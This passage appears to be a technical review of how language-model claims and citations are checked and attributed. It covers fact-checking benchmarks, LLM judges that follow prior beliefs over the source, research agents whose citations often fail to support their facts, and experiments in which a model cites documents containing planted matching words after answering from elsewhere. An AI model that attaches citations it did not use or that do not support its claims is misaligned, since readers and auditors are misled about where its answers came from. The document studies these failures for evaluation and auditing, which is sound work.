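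| Dataset | TRUE | AttrScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 79 / 80 | 76 / 71 | 83 / 82 |
| Wikipedia questions | 83 / 83 | 68 / 67 | 82 / 82 |
| Government reports | 79 / 78 | 76 / 52 | 79 / 70 |

The better checkers were wrong on about one item in five. On government reports, AttrScore's accuracy was almost as high as the others', but its balanced accuracy was close to chance, so it must have given nearly all the items the same verdict. The labels aren't perfect either, since the two annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

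### Little progress on the average score

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 human-labeled claims in 11 datasets. In October 2025, *HalluGuard* listed an average balanced accuracy of 77.6 percent for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. By November 2026, the best average on the public leaderboard was 79.45 percent, for a decision model called nimble-v4-max. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51 percent for their own commercial system, but the 0.06-point difference is too small to mean anything.

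GauntletScore combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson compared it with each model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
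| General model C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Models A and C have similar averages, but C catches more unsupported claims and raises more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. Model A would catch 68 of them and raise about 95 false alarms, while Model C would catch about 80 and raise about 183. About 42 percent of A's warnings would be correct, compared with 30 percent of C's. A reader who has to follow up every warning may prefer A, even though it misses about a third of the unsupported claims.

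Models A and B were more reliable when they agreed that a claim was supported. Both confidently found support for a fifth of the claims in the full test set, and they were right 98.7 percent of the time, well above the 78 percent of claims that the document supports overall. This fits with support being easier to confirm than its absence, since a model that has found the evidence has little left to search for.

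Simple rules are a poor substitute for judgment. GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. On the full test, this rule rejected 107 supported claims and only 29 unsupported ones. A strict version of the rule would reject the 40 percent claim because the number 40 does not appear in the trial report.

Longer documents also seem harder to check. Model A's balanced accuracy was 80.2 percent on documents under 200 words and 74.7 percent on documents of 800 words or more, though the two groups contain different mixes of datasets. Most contracts are far longer than 800 words.

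The leading published systems score about 60 percent on ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, compared with 87 to 91 percent on RAGTruth. ExpertQA may be hard, but wrong labels can also lower scores. The error analysis in *AttributionBench* (2024) includes a claim that no checker could verify from the extracted evidence, although the original web page may support it. A test that provides only an excerpt can therefore mark a correct verdict as wrong.

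### Models find more support than people do

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares human and GPT-4o judgments from a shared test for systems that retrieve documents and write cited answers. People made about 11,000 judgments of whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supports an answer sentence, and GPT-4o judged the same pairs. Its prompt suggested asking whether the statement could follow the words "according to the citation", which is close to the AIS test.

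When people labelled pairs without seeing GPT-4o's label, they and GPT-4o chose the same label 56 percent of the time. People chose "no support" for 35 percent of pairs, while GPT-4o chose it for only 18 percent. When people chose "no support", GPT-4o did too for about two in five pairs and usually chose "partial support" for the rest. Agreement rose to 72 percent when people could see GPT-4o's label first, but part of that increase may come from people deferring to the model.

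Thakur and colleagues had another person re-examine 537 cases in which GPT-4o and a human judge disagreed, without seeing either label. This person agreed with GPT-4o in about half of the cases and with the first judge in about a third. A common human mistake was to overlook a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage and mark "no support", even though the passages were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long. GPT-4o tended to miss unsupported details at the end of an answer sentence, and it sometimes gave partial credit because the answer and the passage shared a theme.

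Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative for judging support. Their evidence is stronger for comparing systems than for checking individual claims. Humans and GPT-4o ranked the 45 submissions similarly, but 56 percent agreement gives a reader little basis for deciding whether a particular claim lacks support.

### Linking an error to the passage it distorts

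An attributor that returns an empty list leaves the reader with the whole document to search. For the over-50 claim, it would be more useful to point to [3], where the reader can see "over 65" at once. Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, call this error-tolerant attribution. It asks for the smallest set of source sentences that best helps a reader judge the claim, whether or not they support it. The sentences can fall into these categories:

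- Evidence supports the claim, as [2] and [3] do for the original answer.
- A contradiction conflicts with it, as [3] conflicts with "60 percent".
- A near match resembles it but differs in some detail, as [3] does for "over 50".
- An expected span is where the information would normally appear. For the Denmark claim, this might be [1], which introduces the trial.
- "None" means that no sentence is more relevant than the others.

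Ernst and colleagues define a perfect selection A\* from document D for a generated sentence g by this condition:

> I(g ; D \ A\* | A\*) = 0

The condition means that once a reader has A\*, the rest of the document adds no information about whether g is faithful to the source. If A\* is a near match, the reader can reject the claim without reading further. But the condition assumes that the search has ruled out every other sentence. An imperfect attributor may return a near match because it missed the real evidence, such as a later table with results for everyone over 50.

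Ernst and colleagues annotated 300 model-written summaries of interviews and meetings. In a sample of unfaithful summary sentences, 11 percent had a contradiction in the source, 36 percent had a near match, 36 percent had only a passage where the information would be expected, and 17 percent had none of these. The system can therefore usually point to some passage in the source, though a passage where the information would be expected is rather weak help.

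Gemini 2.0 Flash found the annotated sentences with an F1 of 0.61, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.57. An entailment model that compared the claim with one source sentence at a time scored 0.09. The annotators often disagreed about which sentences to include, so an F1 of 0.61 may understate how useful Gemini's choices were.

Four research students then judged whether summary sentences were faithful, with or without highlights in the source:

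| Highlights | Time per sentence without → with | Balanced accuracy without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 108 → 76 seconds | 78% → 82% |
| Chosen by Gemini | 118 → 86 seconds | 77% → 68% |

The human highlights cut the time by 30 percent and may have helped accuracy slightly. Ernst and colleagues call these documents long, but they average only 950 words. In a smaller test with two annotators and 14 documents, Gemini's highlights saved nearly as much time but lowered accuracy by 9 points. Highlights from an untrained model had also made people faster and less accurate in the experiment by Radevski and colleagues. Neither study is large, but together they are a reason to worry about imperfect highlights.

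Linking errors to the source can also help to correct them. Llama 3.1 8B fixed 3 of 20 unfaithful sentences when given the full source and 13 when given only the linked sentences. Claude 3.5 Haiku fixed 9 with the full source, 6 with only the linked sentences, and 10 with the full source with highlights. Haiku, the stronger model, apparently made better use of the context.

### Does the judge go by what it already believes?

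A judge can also accept a claim because it learned the same thing in training. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without any evidence, and it reached a verdict on about half of them. If such a model receives a document, its verdict may still come partly from memory.

To test this, an experimenter has to make the source disagree with what the model believes. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, did so with short reference answers. They replaced each correct reference with a wrong one, and told the judge to mark candidate answers by the reference it was given. For each question, one candidate matched the original reference and one matched the replacement. The replacement was either a random answer of the same type or a plausible wrong answer. These are accuracy percentages on SciQ, a set of science questions,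 where most judges did worst:

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 96.0 | 36.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 98.6 | 49.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.1 |

The original-reference scores in the table come from the random-replacement test. When the replacement matched what the judge believed, accuracy barely fell. This is good evidence that the conflict with the judge's beliefs, not the unusual task, caused the failures.

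The most common failure was the opposite one, in which judges rejected a candidate that matched the replacement because they treated it as false. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50 percent, so GPT-4o's 49.8 could come almost entirely from rejections. Llama scored only 36.2, so it must have accepted the familiar answer against the reference in at least 27 percent of the cases where that answer was the candidate. Both kinds of error therefore occur, and a judge may flag a true summary as unsupported when the document reports a surprising result.

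In Lee and colleagues' results, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, which suggests that the problem is not the fundamental limitation they call it. The reasoning version of Qwen3 also did far better than the ordinary one. Size alone didn't help, so training seems to matter more.

The test also used bare reference answers, whereas a document provides context that may make a model more likely to accept an unexpected claim. Interference was weaker for fast-changing facts, which a model has learned less firmly. For the same reason, a private report on a new drug should cause less interference, unless its results contradict something widely known.

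Following the supplied text can lead a judge astray too, if that text is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. Judges had to notice that an answer cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced. They received both texts and, in some conditions, a status record from which the experimenters had deleted the replacement. The table shows how many of 24 such faults each judge caught:

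| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record with a warning about omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

"No replacement recorded" was true, but the judges took it to mean that nothing was wrong and missed faults they could find from the texts alone. With the warning, the three stronger models caught most of those faults again, but they also raised false alarms again. GPT-5.5, for example, flagged 8 of 48 RFCs that were still in force, the same number as with the texts alone, whereas it had flagged none when given the record without the warning. After the warning, it seems to have ignored the record rather than weighing it against the texts.

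### Instructions, quotations and separate judges

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to use only the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests clinical answers against guidelines, instructs its judge to treat the quoted passage as the only evidence and the question only as context. If the judge can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one less favorable to the claim.

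Lee and colleagues measured how much instructions help GPT-4o. On SciQ, a more forceful instruction reduced the loss caused by random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because the reasoning led the model back to its prior beliefs. With plausible replacements, the same reasoning prompt reduced the loss slightly, from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

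Requiring evidence makes it harder for a judge to rely on memory unnoticed. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) accepts a "supported" verdict only if the judge has rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and has marked the evidence as covering the claim's assertions. If the judge has also rated a passage as contradicting the claim, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". A person can inspect the passages. But the same judge rates them, so a model relying on memory that the drug works for everyone over 50 could rate [3] as support and satisfy every rule.

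A separate judge removes a different source of bias. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), an isolated checker sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the reasoning of the model that proposed the claim can't sway it, though its own training still may. For exact values, such as a savings goal of $20,000, the system compares the claim with the stored figure mechanically, without a model. Combining methods may also help. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of factual errors to answers and measured whether the scores fell accordingly. Plain language-model judges generally did worse than the other techniques, which included pairing a language model with an entailment model.

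A designer can check for interference by editing the source. Changing the 12 in sentence [3] to 16 makes the fall only 20 percent. If a judge still passes the 40 percent claim, it is not checking the claim reliably against the document.

### Language models that score language models

Many of the scores for attributors come from language-model judges. If the judge and the attributor tend to make the same mistakes, the judge will score those mistakes as correct. The TREC re-examination gives some reason for concern, because Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o on the disputed pairs much more often than the independent person did.

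The highlights that Ernst and colleagues tested affected automatic judges and people differently. When GPT-4o judged summary sentences from selected source sentences alone, its balanced accuracy was 73.4 percent with Gemini's selection and 67.6 percent with the human one. Most of the other automatic judges also did better with Gemini's, but people became less accurate with Gemini's highlights and slightly more accurate with the human ones. An evaluation run entirely by models would therefore have favored the highlights that served readers worse. The human tests were small and used different documents, so this finding is tentative.

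Using a panel of different models does not solve the problem. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), averaging judges with different thresholds only produces another threshold, with no evidence that it is right. The paper's remedy is to compare the judges with human labels and bound the remaining error. Those labels are expensive and, as TREC found, sometimes wrong, but their errors are less likely to match the model's.

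### Do the citations in research agents' reports hold up?

Research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked each citation in three ways: whether the link works, whether the page is on the claim's topic, and whether it supports the facts. A language model made the last two judgments. These are some of the results, in percent:

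| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score fell from 79 to 17 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 percent. Relevance stayed above 92 percent. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

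The scoring may explain some of this. A citation at the end of a passage counts for every uncited sentence before it, so a sentence that the agent never meant to attribute to that page can fail. The judge also checks each sentence against one source at a time, so if a sentence combines facts from two pages, both citations can fail even though the pages together support it. Deeper searches probably produce more such sentences.

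The judge marks a fact as unsupported if it is absent from the retrieved text. The relevance check used only about the first 5,000 characters of the page. If the factual check used the same excerpt, some of the facts marked unsupported would have had evidence later on the page.

Other tests give much better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracies of 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with search, from an evaluation framework called FACT. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10 to 20 percent of the claims in agents' financial reports could not be verified from their citations. In one example, a report states that a British regulator closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the cited page gives the closing date as 3 November. The page is about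 the right case, so a relevance check would pass it.

These tests used different systems, questions and rules for matching sentences to citations. *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for agents' reports, lets an uncited sentence inherit a citation only from earlier sentences that it depends on for its meaning, and treats the inherited source as a candidate that may be irrelevant. That is fairer to the agent than applying a citation to everything before it. Because the tests differ, the share of unsupported citations remains uncertain, ranging from 6 to 61 percent in these results. But a working link to a relevant page is clearly weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

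## Does supporting evidence show where the answer came from?

A model that learned the 40 percent figure in training can repeat it without using the trial report. An attributor can still attach [2] and [3] to the answer, and the citation will be correct.

### What a reader needs and what an auditor needs

Worledge and colleagues define corroborative attribution, the search for support, and contributive attribution, the search for causes, with one formula:

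> A = { (z, s) : v(z, s) ≥ α }

Here z is a piece of the answer, s is a source, and v is an evaluator that scores the pair. The set A contains every pair that scores at least α. For corroborative attribution, v can test whether s entails z. For contributive attribution, v is a counterfactual test that also depends on the model that wrote the answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied contributive attribution to the text in a model's prompt instead of its training data.

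A reader who wants to check the 40 percent claim needs corroborative attribution, because [2] and [3] support the claim however the model arrived at it. Someone auditing the system needs contributive attribution. If the researchers correct their report to say that deaths fell only from 20 to 16 per hundred, a system that relies on the report will change its answer to 20 percent, while a system that relies on memory may still answer 40. Before the correction, both gave the same answer with the same good citation. An auditor may also want to know which sentence a model misread when it wrote "60 percent", or whether someone planted text in the document to manipulate the answer.

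*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers also need to know whether the system used the cited document, so that they can judge the answer by the credibility of its source. This seems unnecessary for a reader who opens the document and finds the evidence there. It matters more to the many readers who don't open it, since they are trusting the process that produced the answer. A search for passages that agree with a remembered claim may also miss passages that disagree.

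### An experiment with planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested for what they call post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. They used Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The questions were 1,444 real ones from the Natural Questions dataset, and the model received five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

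1. The model answers the question and cites passages for short pieces of its answer, typically about four tokens long. One example is "Carl Weathers", in an answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.
2. The experimenters add those words to a different document.
3. The model answers again with the altered document among its inputs.
4. If the same words appear in the new answer, the experimenters check whether the model now cites the altered document for them.

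In one case, they added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited it. The results depended on which document received the words:

| Altered document | Answers that kept the same words | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

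The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". This figure is the share of planted documents that the model cited in one of three conditions, not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The passages the model originally cited were still in its input, so it could have answered from them and then added another citation because the words matched. The results are better evidence that a few matching words can trigger a citation, especially in a document on the right subject. A support checker could catch the citation of Nixon's speech for the cast of *Rocky* because it is plainly incorrect, but the same check would miss a remembered answer with a correct citation attached.

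Wallat and colleagues also tested whether the altered documents could have produced the answers. Given only the altered document, the model repeated the original words in 14 to 21 percent of the cases where it had cited that document. Given only passages it had originally cited, it did so in about 30 to 41 percent. The gap suggests that most altered documents did not contain the claim. But the second rate is surprisingly low, so the model's answers evidently varied a good deal for other reasons.

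### Why the finished text is not enough

Suppose a model writes the same sentence in two runs, once by using the report and once from memory. A retriever that compares the sentence with the report returns the same scores both times because its input is the same. A language model that reads the finished answer and the report also receives the same input in both cases, so even if it judges support very well, it cannot tell which run used the report.

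The text sometimes contains clues to where the answer came from, but only where the document differs from whatever else the model could have learned. If the report misprinted 18 deaths per hundred as 12, the true fall was only 10 percent, and other accounts of the trial would presumably give that figure. An answer of 40 percent would be strong evidence that the model used the misprinted report.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that no one can observe the faithfulness of a citation from a model's inputs and outputs alone, so researchers must examine its internal computation. This is right about a single answer but too strong if an experimenter can change the inputs. Deleting a passage and measuring the effect on the answer is a causal experiment, even if nobody can inspect the inside of the model.

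### Deleting parts of the document

The ContextCite method runs this experiment many times:

1. Choose a random subset of the document's sentences to keep, and delete the rest.
2. Compute the probability p that the model, given the shortened document, would produce the original statement.
3. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and therefore suit a linear model better than probabilities do.
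4. Repeat with other random subsets, then fit this equation to the results:

> predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if the document includes sentence i and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's attribution score. The equation is called a surrogate because it stands in for the much more complicated language model. The fitting method, LASSO, sets many weights to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and LASSO therefore needs few runs. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 subsets for a context of 98 sentences.

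The simpler alternative is leave-one-out, which deletes each sentence in turn. It would take 98 runs in this example, and it can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose the log-odds are 3 (a probability of 95 percent) when the model has what it needs to produce the claim, and −3 (5 percent) when it does not. The table gives the scores for two sentences, leaving aside the small reduction that LASSO applies to the weights:

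| What the model needs | Drop when one sentence is deleted | Weight of each sentence in the linear equation |
|---|---|---|
| Either sentence | 0 | 3 |
| Both sentences | 6 | 3 |
| Neither, because it remembers the answer | 0 | 0 |

If two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out scores both zero, because one remains whenever the other is deleted. The linear equation avoids this because some of the random subsets omit both. But it gives the same weights to sentences that repeat each other as to sentences that, like [2] and [3], work only in combination.

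A common test of such scores is to use them to predict the effect of deleting various sets of sentences, then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller ran this test on three datasets in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026). ContextCite's correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97 for two 8-billion-parameter models, and between 0.77 and 0.90 for a 32-billion-parameter model. All three models had their lowest correlation on HotpotQA, where one would expect a sum of separate effects to fit worst because the questions require combining facts.

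Running the deletions on a smaller model would take less compute, but *AttriBoT* (2024), which develops more efficient approximations of leave-one-out, reports that smaller substitutes give scores less faithful to the original model's.

### When the document and memory agree

A score of zero may mean that the model answered from memory, in which case, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, a contributive method should attribute nothing to the document. But the model might also have used [3] and been able to answer from memory without it. Deleting [3] would then have no effect, even though [3] contributed to the original answer. ContextCite can handle a fact that appears twice in the document by deleting both copies, but it cannot delete what the model learned in training.

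Trinh and colleagues studied this problem by controlling what three models knew. They trained each model further on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave it multiple-choice questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three from a collection left out of this training. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods.

The extra training changed which passages scored highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores based on the answer's probability generally fell, while those of TokenShapley, which uses hidden states, changed only slightly. Trinh and colleagues then added rules to guess from each method's scores which passages came from the training collection. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

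They regard the changed rankings as a fault, because a passage that contributes to an answer should keep its score whether or not the model has also learned the fact in training. That is debatable, because if training led a model to rely on memory, the passage did contribute less and a lower score would be correct. The guessing test has a different weakness: its labels record which collection a passage came from, not whether the model used it. The results still support the narrower conclusion that an auditor can't tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or only repeated something the model had already learned.

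### Reading attention and hidden states

Other methods use the numbers that a model computes while it processes the text. Phukan and colleagues (2024) match averaged hidden states, much as the second method in LAQuer does. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next one.

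For each token in the answer, Ding and colleagues take the two document tokens with the highest attention weights, then combine these pairs for the whole phrase. Most language models process text from left to right. In the answer "The company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively," the model reaches "one" before "2012", so its attention at "one" can't reflect which year the figure belongs to. The method therefore parses the sentence's grammar, finds the other words in the same fact, and adds their evidence.

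On QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN, two datasets with human-labelled evidence, the results with Qwen2 as the model were as follows:

| Method | QuoteSum accuracy | VERI-GRAN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average hidden states | 80.4% | 67.1% |
| Attention | 79.4% | 70.9% |
| Attention with grammar | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4, prompted with two examples | 90.6% | 62.1% |

Attention alone is no better than hidden states on QuoteSum, so most of the improvement comes from adding the rest of the fact. This fits the earlier evidence that fragments such as "the fall was 40 percent" need their context. It also helps explain why simpler methods, such as hidden-state matching in LAQuer and attention in the DecompTune tests, did poorly.

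Ding and colleagues also tested whether the chosen passages caused the answers. They deleted the passage that each method chose and measured how far the log-probability of the answer phrase fell. For answers that Qwen2 wrote on QuoteSum, deleting a random passage lowered it by 0.81, deleting the passage their method chose lowered it by 6.17, and deleting the best possible choice lowered it by 6.41. When they had Llama 2 process Qwen2's answers and used Llama 2's attention to choose the passage instead, the fall was 6.18.

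They present this last result as a sign of flexibility, since the method still works when the model that wrote the answer is inaccessible. But Llama 2's attention can't contain a record of how Qwen2 wrote its answer. It can only help to find passages that match or support the answer, and in these data those were also the passages that Qwen2 depended on. The answers mostly copied the documents, and the test used only words that a separate method had identified as dependent on context. If Qwen2 could have given an answer from memory, a passage might support that answer without having caused it.

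### Citations from a single attention head

A language model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, takes all its citations from a single head. Earlier research had found that a few "retrieval heads" concentrate on relevant passages in long inputs, and that removing them makes models worse at recalling facts from those inputs.

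To choose the head, the method has the model answer 200 sample questions and uses a separate encoder to match clauses of the answers to similar source sentences. The best head is the one whose strongest attention falls most reliably on the matching sentence, without settling on one sentence when there is no match. The model then answers new questions with no instruction to cite. For each clause, the method adds up the head's attention to each source sentence, scales the totals to sum to 1, and computes a confidence score:

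> confidence = largest share − H / ln M

M is the number of sentences and H is the entropy of the shares, so H / ln M is 1 if attention is spread evenly and 0 if it all falls on one sentence. If the confidence is above −0.7, the method cites every sentence whose share is more than half the largest share.

Suppose the drug trial report has 100 sentences, [2] and [3] each receive a quarter of the attention, and the rest is spread evenly. The confidence is 0.25 − 0.72 = −0.47, so the method cites [2] and [3]. If attention were spread evenly over all 100 sentences, the confidence would be 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, and the method would cite nothing. The fixed cut-off works only for long documents, because with three sentences the confidence cannot fall below −0.67 and the method would always cite something.

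These are average citation F1 scores on LongBench-Cite:

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Prompting five open models to cite | 19.7–64.6 |
| Prompting GPT-4o to cite | 65.6 |
| Post-hoc matching by vector similarity | 65.8–68.2 |
| LongCite-8B, trained to cite | 72.0 |
| One attention head, in four models | 82.7–86.4 |

Reading the head also raised the score for LongCite-8B's own citations from 72.0 to 86.4. So a model can apparently locate good evidence in its input and still write poor citations.

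However, the comparison does not include a cross-encoder or a language model that reads the finished answer with the document, so it does not show how the head would compare with grounding after the fact. The paper also does not prove the word "faithful" in its full title. The head was chosen by similarity to the answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the answer, but none of the reported experiments tested whether deleting the cited sentences changed the answer. The manuscript's limitations section describes an unrelated method for merging fine-tuned models, which is a reason for some caution about its details.

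*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) uses several attention heads to attribute answers about documents with images. It outperformed prompting the same model by more than 20 percent, took 2.2 seconds instead of 15.7, and matched GPT-5.4. But when no passage or image reaches its threshold, it returns the highest-scoring one, so an unsupported claim still gets a citation.

It is probably best to treat reading attention as neither retrieval nor grounding, since it has features of both. It scores every sentence and keeps the highest without explicitly judging support, as retrieval does, but the scores come from a model processing the question, the document and the answer so far together, as in grounding. Its success suggests that retrieval falls short because it lacks context, and that a system can use context without writing out a verdict. But a model can also attend to a sentence it has misread, so a high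 weight on [3] would not distinguish "40 percent" from "60 percent".

### What triggers a citation

Van Dort and Heuss studied how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to add a citation when it answers a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question twice, once with a sentence that gives the answer and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured the effect:

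> score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term measures the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence. "Clean" is the run with the relevant document, "corrupted" is the run with the irrelevant one, and "patched" is the corrupted run with some values copied from the clean run. A score of 1 means the copied values fully restored the preference for citing.

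The values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was identical in both runs. Early layers of the model seem to mark a name that appears in both the document and the question, and later layers use this mark to determine whether the model cites. The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names and may run separately from the process that produces the answer. They restored more than 90 percent of missing citations by strengthening the components involved, with almost no effect on the answers.

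This fits the planted-word experiment, where matching words also triggered citations. But the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them apart from the relevant ones. The model may use more of the content when a document is about Uganda but doesn't mention its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces its answers, which they would have to do to show that the two processes are separate.

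### Asking the model for its source

The most direct approach is to ask the model whether it used the document. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the reply in *Context or Knowledge*, using 155 simple facts and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was given a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to label the source of its answer as "context" or "knowledge".

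As a model processes text, it stores vectors for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when it processes later tokens. The experimenters changed these stored vectors after the model had answered and before they asked about the source:

| Change to the stored vectors | Replies that changed |
|---|---|
| Delete those for a document that supplied a false answer | 0% |
| Replace that document's with those of an irrelevant one | 0% |
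| Replace an irrelevant document's with those of one that states the answer | 0% |
| Replace those for the question and answer with ones from a run with the other kind of document | 100% |

These results held for all four models. The models could still quote a replacement document when asked, so they had access to it, but their replies depended instead on vectors stored while processing the question and producing the answer. On the two smaller models, shifting these vectors in a particular direction reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of replies, while random shifts reversed at most 1.1 percent. Applying the same kind of shift while the model was answering also switched the answer's source between the document and memory in 51 to 85 percent of cases.

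This does not show that the replies are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model gave the expected reply before any change. For the document "The capital of France is Paris", the expected reply was "context", but a model that already knew the answer could have ignored the document. The stored vectors may record that the document contained the answer, that the model used it, or both.

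These vectors depend only on the text and the model, so the same model can rebuild them by processing exactly the same prompt and answer again. An auditor with access to the original model and the full prompt could therefore examine them later. A different model would compute its own vectors from the same text, and these would not record how the first model reached its answer. If a person wrote or edited the answer, no model's vectors can show where that person's words came from.
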